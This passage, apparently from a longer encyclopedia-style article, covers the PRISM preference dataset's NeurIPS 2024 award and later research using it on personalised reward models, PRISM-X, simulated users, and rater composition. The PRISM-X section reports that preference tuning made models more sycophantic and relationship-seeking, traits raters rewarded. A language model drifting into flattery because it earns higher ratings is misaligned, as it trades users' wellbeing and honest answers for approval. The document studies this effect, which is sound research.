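On 11 December 2024, NeurIPS announced that the paper had won the Best Paper award in its Datasets and Benchmarks track, which had 460 papers that year. The committee members were Yulia Gel, Ludwig Schmidt, Elena Simperl, Joaquin Vanschoren and Xing Xie. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards* (Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues, 2024), the committee praised PRISM for its unique perspective on how people interact with language models, its demographic diversity, and its inclusion of subjective and multicultural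 views. It also said the paper had high societal value and made research on pluralism and disagreement in RLHF possible.

The citation focuses on the dataset and the research it would allow, and doesn't mention the rankings or the welfare experiment. The award went to the paper, so Bartolo shares it with the eleven co-authors listed in the press release from NeurIPS (2024).

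## Later tests with the same data and the same participants

The 2024 case studies did not settle how much people really differ in what they want from a model. In 2025, other researchers began using PRISM to check whose views existing reward models match and to build reward models for individual people.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score every possible answer to each question, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the percentages of people who chose each answer. The match with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. It depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. In a set of US opinion surveys, however, the seven models tended to match the same groups best, especially people from the South with less formal education. Prompts meant to steer the models towards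 a particular group did not overcome this.

Closely spaced reward model scores, rather than opinions, could explain the pattern. A reward model whose scores are close together produces nearly even percentages, which will resemble those of any group whose members are evenly divided.

Modelling one person is harder, because each participant gave so few ratings. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, counted an average of 19.5 examples per person, and ran their PRISM experiments on six people with more than 50 pairs each. Ordinary reward models trained on 10 to 40 of a person's choices did little better than guessing. The Drift method needs less data because it starts from about 40 ready-made attributes, such as "concise" or "emotional", and estimates only how much each one matters to the person. With 40 examples, it predicted choices much better, though six unusually active people are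 weak evidence for a general claim. Kim and colleagues also pointed out that researchers can't tell from old ratings whether someone likes a newly written response, so they would have to ask the same users again.

Pooled reward models, which are trained on everyone's choices, were hard to beat. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used PRISM data that earlier researchers had filtered to favour personalisation. A pooled model predicted 63.3% of preferences, while three earlier personalised methods reached 57% to 58%. P-GenRM, which first writes a description of the person and a list of criteria, reached 65.3%, or 68.1% when the researchers averaged 24 scorings.

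### The participants return

In September 2025, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, returned to try models trained on the ratings they had given two years earlier. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the results in *PRISM-X*. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale worked on both studies, but Bartolo is not an author of the second.

The participants compared four models, all from Meta's open Llama family. The first was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as Meta had released it. To make the second, the researchers tuned that model on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. For each pair of responses, this training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. If two people prefer opposite responses to the same prompt, their ratings pull the model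 in opposite directions.

The third model avoids this conflict by giving each person a code, a set of numbers that the software places before their prompt as if it were ten extra words. Training adjusts the codes and the model together, so the model can learn to take sides when it receives Ana's code and to lay out the arguments when it receives Ben's. Every code is a mixture of the same few components, so what the model learns from one person can help it with another.

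The fourth model received a description of the user in its prompt. Some descriptions contained only demographic details, while others added a summary that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written from the person's survey answers and old conversations. Some participants got a version with 8 billion parameters and others got one with 70 billion, but these variations made little difference.

Each participant completed four rounds, one for each of the original conversation types and one on emotional wellbeing. They sent a prompt, saw four unlabelled responses and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

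| Model | First choices | Rating against untuned model (0–100 scale) | Weekly price against untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned with individual codes | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | – | – |
| Personalised by prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the untuned one, even on emotional wellbeing, which was not one of the original conversation types. About three quarters of the gain in ratings came without any individual tailoring. The individually tuned model led the pooled one by 1.5 points in the ratings, a statistically significant difference. Its lead in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and its lead in the final rankings was not significant either.

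Kirk and colleagues found no evidence that training a model on people with contradictory preferences made it suit them less well, and suggest that most users benefit from the preferences they share. They also note that returning participants may have raised the same subjects as before, so the pooled model could already have learned what suited them. The experiment had no condition in which Ana used Ben's code, so it can't show that the remaining 1.5 points came from adapting the model to Ana's tastes.

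### What the tuning changed

The tuned models wrote longer responses, with first replies averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the untuned model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked. If length itself caused that increase, the extra 49 characters would raise a tuned model's odds by about 25% over the untuned model's. The pooled model's odds of being picked were 31% higher than the untuned model's, so length could explain most of its early lead.

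Adjusting for length also removed most of the evidence against personalised prompting. The adjustment greatly reduced the pooled model's advantage, but the individually tuned model kept a significant lead over the untuned one. Kirk and colleagues add that they did not optimise their prompts and that prompting probably works better with stronger models.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 score the responses for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Tuning raised sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend and encouraging emotional connection) by 0.63, and specificity (concrete, relevant content) by 0.46. At a given length, participants gave higher ratings to responses with more of each trait, and specificity had the strongest effect. Multiplying each increase by the trait's effect on ratings gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1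 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. On these figures, sycophancy added to the tuned models' appeal, but less than specificity did.

This gives some experimental support to the 2024 paper's warning that people's preferences can be bad for them, though a session of about 52 minutes can't show whether a more flattering model harms anyone. Kirk and colleagues cite other research that links sycophancy to less prosocial behaviour and relationship-seeking AI to emotional attachment.

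Participants' stated preferences had changed little. When shown the instructions they had written for an imaginary AI in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Fewer than half edited them when given the chance, and most edits were small. Meanwhile, the share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, so the agreement is good evidence that the instructions weren't just a product of inexperience. It is weaker evidence of stable tastes, because someone can still endorse a request for honesty after changing their mind about which responses they like.

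### Simulated users

Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users, because asking real people is slow and expensive. Kirk and colleagues checked this shortcut by having GPT-4o play each participant, using the participant's demographic details, description of their values and instructions for an AI.

GPT-4o named a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read their four conversations, and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations instead. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The participants' own ratings agreed with their top-ranked model in 69% of trials, so even a perfect imitation could not be expected to reach 100%.

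The simulated users matched average preferences much better than individual ones. Across all trials, the overall strengths of the four models came out almost the same with simulated users as with real people. A developer could therefore use simulated users to choose a model for the whole population, but would still have little idea which individuals would dislike it.

GPT-4o also showed biases in the simulated conversations. It ranked the first model in its list best 45% of the time and the last only 7%, although the researchers had shuffled the order. It favoured subjects like universal basic income over abortion or Israel and Palestine, and it flattered the models far more than people did. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the researchers used a simple role-playing prompt, so newer models and methods may do better.

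### Stated priorities and actual ratings

In 2024, participants' survey answers were only weakly related to the reasons they gave for choosing a response. In October 2026, Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied this mismatch again in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using 29,347 opening responses rated by 1,396 people. They compared only responses to the same prompt from the same person.

The researchers measured each quality from the survey in more than one way. For safety, one measure counted cautionary phrases in the text, and another used other participants' opinions of how safe the model's responses were. People who gave safety a high priority did not favour responses with more cautionary phrases, but they tended to favour models that others considered safe. Across the seven qualities, the average effect was 0.08 rating points for the text measures, which is indistinguishable from zero,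 and 0.93 for the measures based on other participants' opinions. The effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities.

The survey answers therefore contained some information about what people would reward. Cautionary phrases were a poor measure of safety because they had almost no relation to how safe people found a response. But Chen and colleagues warn that the perceived qualities may also have done better because they average many people's opinions. The effect was also small. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, although the survey had not asked about length.

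Participants' written comments were more useful for learning about their length preferences. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Developers who want to know how long an answer should be seem better off asking people directly than asking how much they value helpfulness.

Personal information barely improved predictions of which response a participant would rate higher. A pooled model picked the higher-rated response in 65.8% of pairs from conversations it had not been trained on. Adding the most helpful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible pooled model without personal information raised it by 1.11 points. Adding demographics and experience with AI made predictions worse.

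Chen and colleagues estimated that the effect of response length varied between people, with an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17, in units that adjust for how widely each person spreads their scores. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses, other things being equal. But most participants had only about six conversations, too few to identify those people. Estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations were almost unrelated. The researchers got similarly unreliable estimates when they simulated real differences of the estimated size, which supports the objection that PRISM has too few ratings per person.

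### Were the responses too alike?

Participants could also score only the responses the models gave them. If two people tell a chatbot that they are grieving, and one wants comfort based on their faith while the other wants secular advice, their scores for four secular responses won't show that difference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that PRISM has this problem even though it used 21 models.

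Their team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, with responses that the researchers had chosen to express different values. On average, people chose a balance between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression, but many leaned one way or the other. Some of this spread is probably noise, since each person's position on each scale was based on only about seven choices. The 21 newer models that the team tested consistently leaned towards secular and self-expressive responses in English. A set of four responses from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time.

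The team then tried to train models towards each set of values using PRISM's original responses, but the four standard methods they tried worked poorly. The methods worked much better when a single model was instructed to write four responses together that represented diverse values. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a separate dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. More than 2,500 of its prompts have choices from at least ten people each, whereas PRISM participants rarely rated the same responses.

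In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (November 2026), Eldagla, Rane and colleagues looked for individual tastes in PRISM and Community Alignment. They built a reward model with one part shared by everyone and a correction for each person. Removing the corrections made no measurable difference to accuracy on Community Alignment, even though its more varied responses and larger number of ratings per person should make individual tastes easier to find. In both datasets, a person's own version of the model predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen person's version did, a comparison that PRISM-X did not include.

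The shortage of ratings can't easily explain the Community Alignment result, because people with at least 200 comparisons gained nothing either. The method could also detect a strong division. After the researchers altered the PRISM data so that two groups had opposite preferences, its accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They accept that it could still miss weaker preferences, or ones that their reward model doesn't represent well. Their Community Alignment test also used only English data, mostly from a sample of 200 people, so it left out much of the cultural variety the dataset was meant to capture.

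Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the released code for LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. The code formatted preferred and rejected responses differently, so a model could tell them apart without learning anything about preferences. Correcting the error cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

### Does it matter who supplies the ratings?

The make-up of the rater pool can matter even when tailoring a model to individuals brings only a small average gain. Suppose 95 of 100 raters share Ana's taste and five share Ben's, and each rater scores their preferred kind of response 90 and the other kind 30. A model tuned on all 100 would write Ana's kind of response for everyone. Tailoring would raise the scores of the five by 60 points each, but the average by only 3. If 95 of the raters shared Ben's taste instead, the same training would produce a model that writes Ben's kind of response.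 PRISM-X compared individual with pooled tuning, but did not compare models tuned on different groups.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues presented a more direct test at the 2026 AAAI conference in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, then tuned separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models tuned on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those tuned on men's. Scores for emotional awareness were about 5 points higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores, so they don't show which model any of these groups would prefer.

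The differences appeared across seven base models, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one model's training. But all seven were tuned on ratings from the same participants, each of whom rated only five responses. Another sample of men and women might produce a different gap. Tuning models on random halves of the participants would show how large a gap could arise by chance.

These results support the 2024 paper's call for care in choosing raters better than its own welfare experiment did, because Ali and colleagues trained models on different groups' ratings. They don't strengthen the claims about regions, because the study didn't compare models tuned on different countries' ratings.

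How developers combine the ratings may matter more than the differences between these groups. In the same study, tuning on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 when the researchers kept only the majority verdict on each response. That difference is more than twice the one between men's and women's ratings. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, so having more training examples probably doesn't explain the difference.
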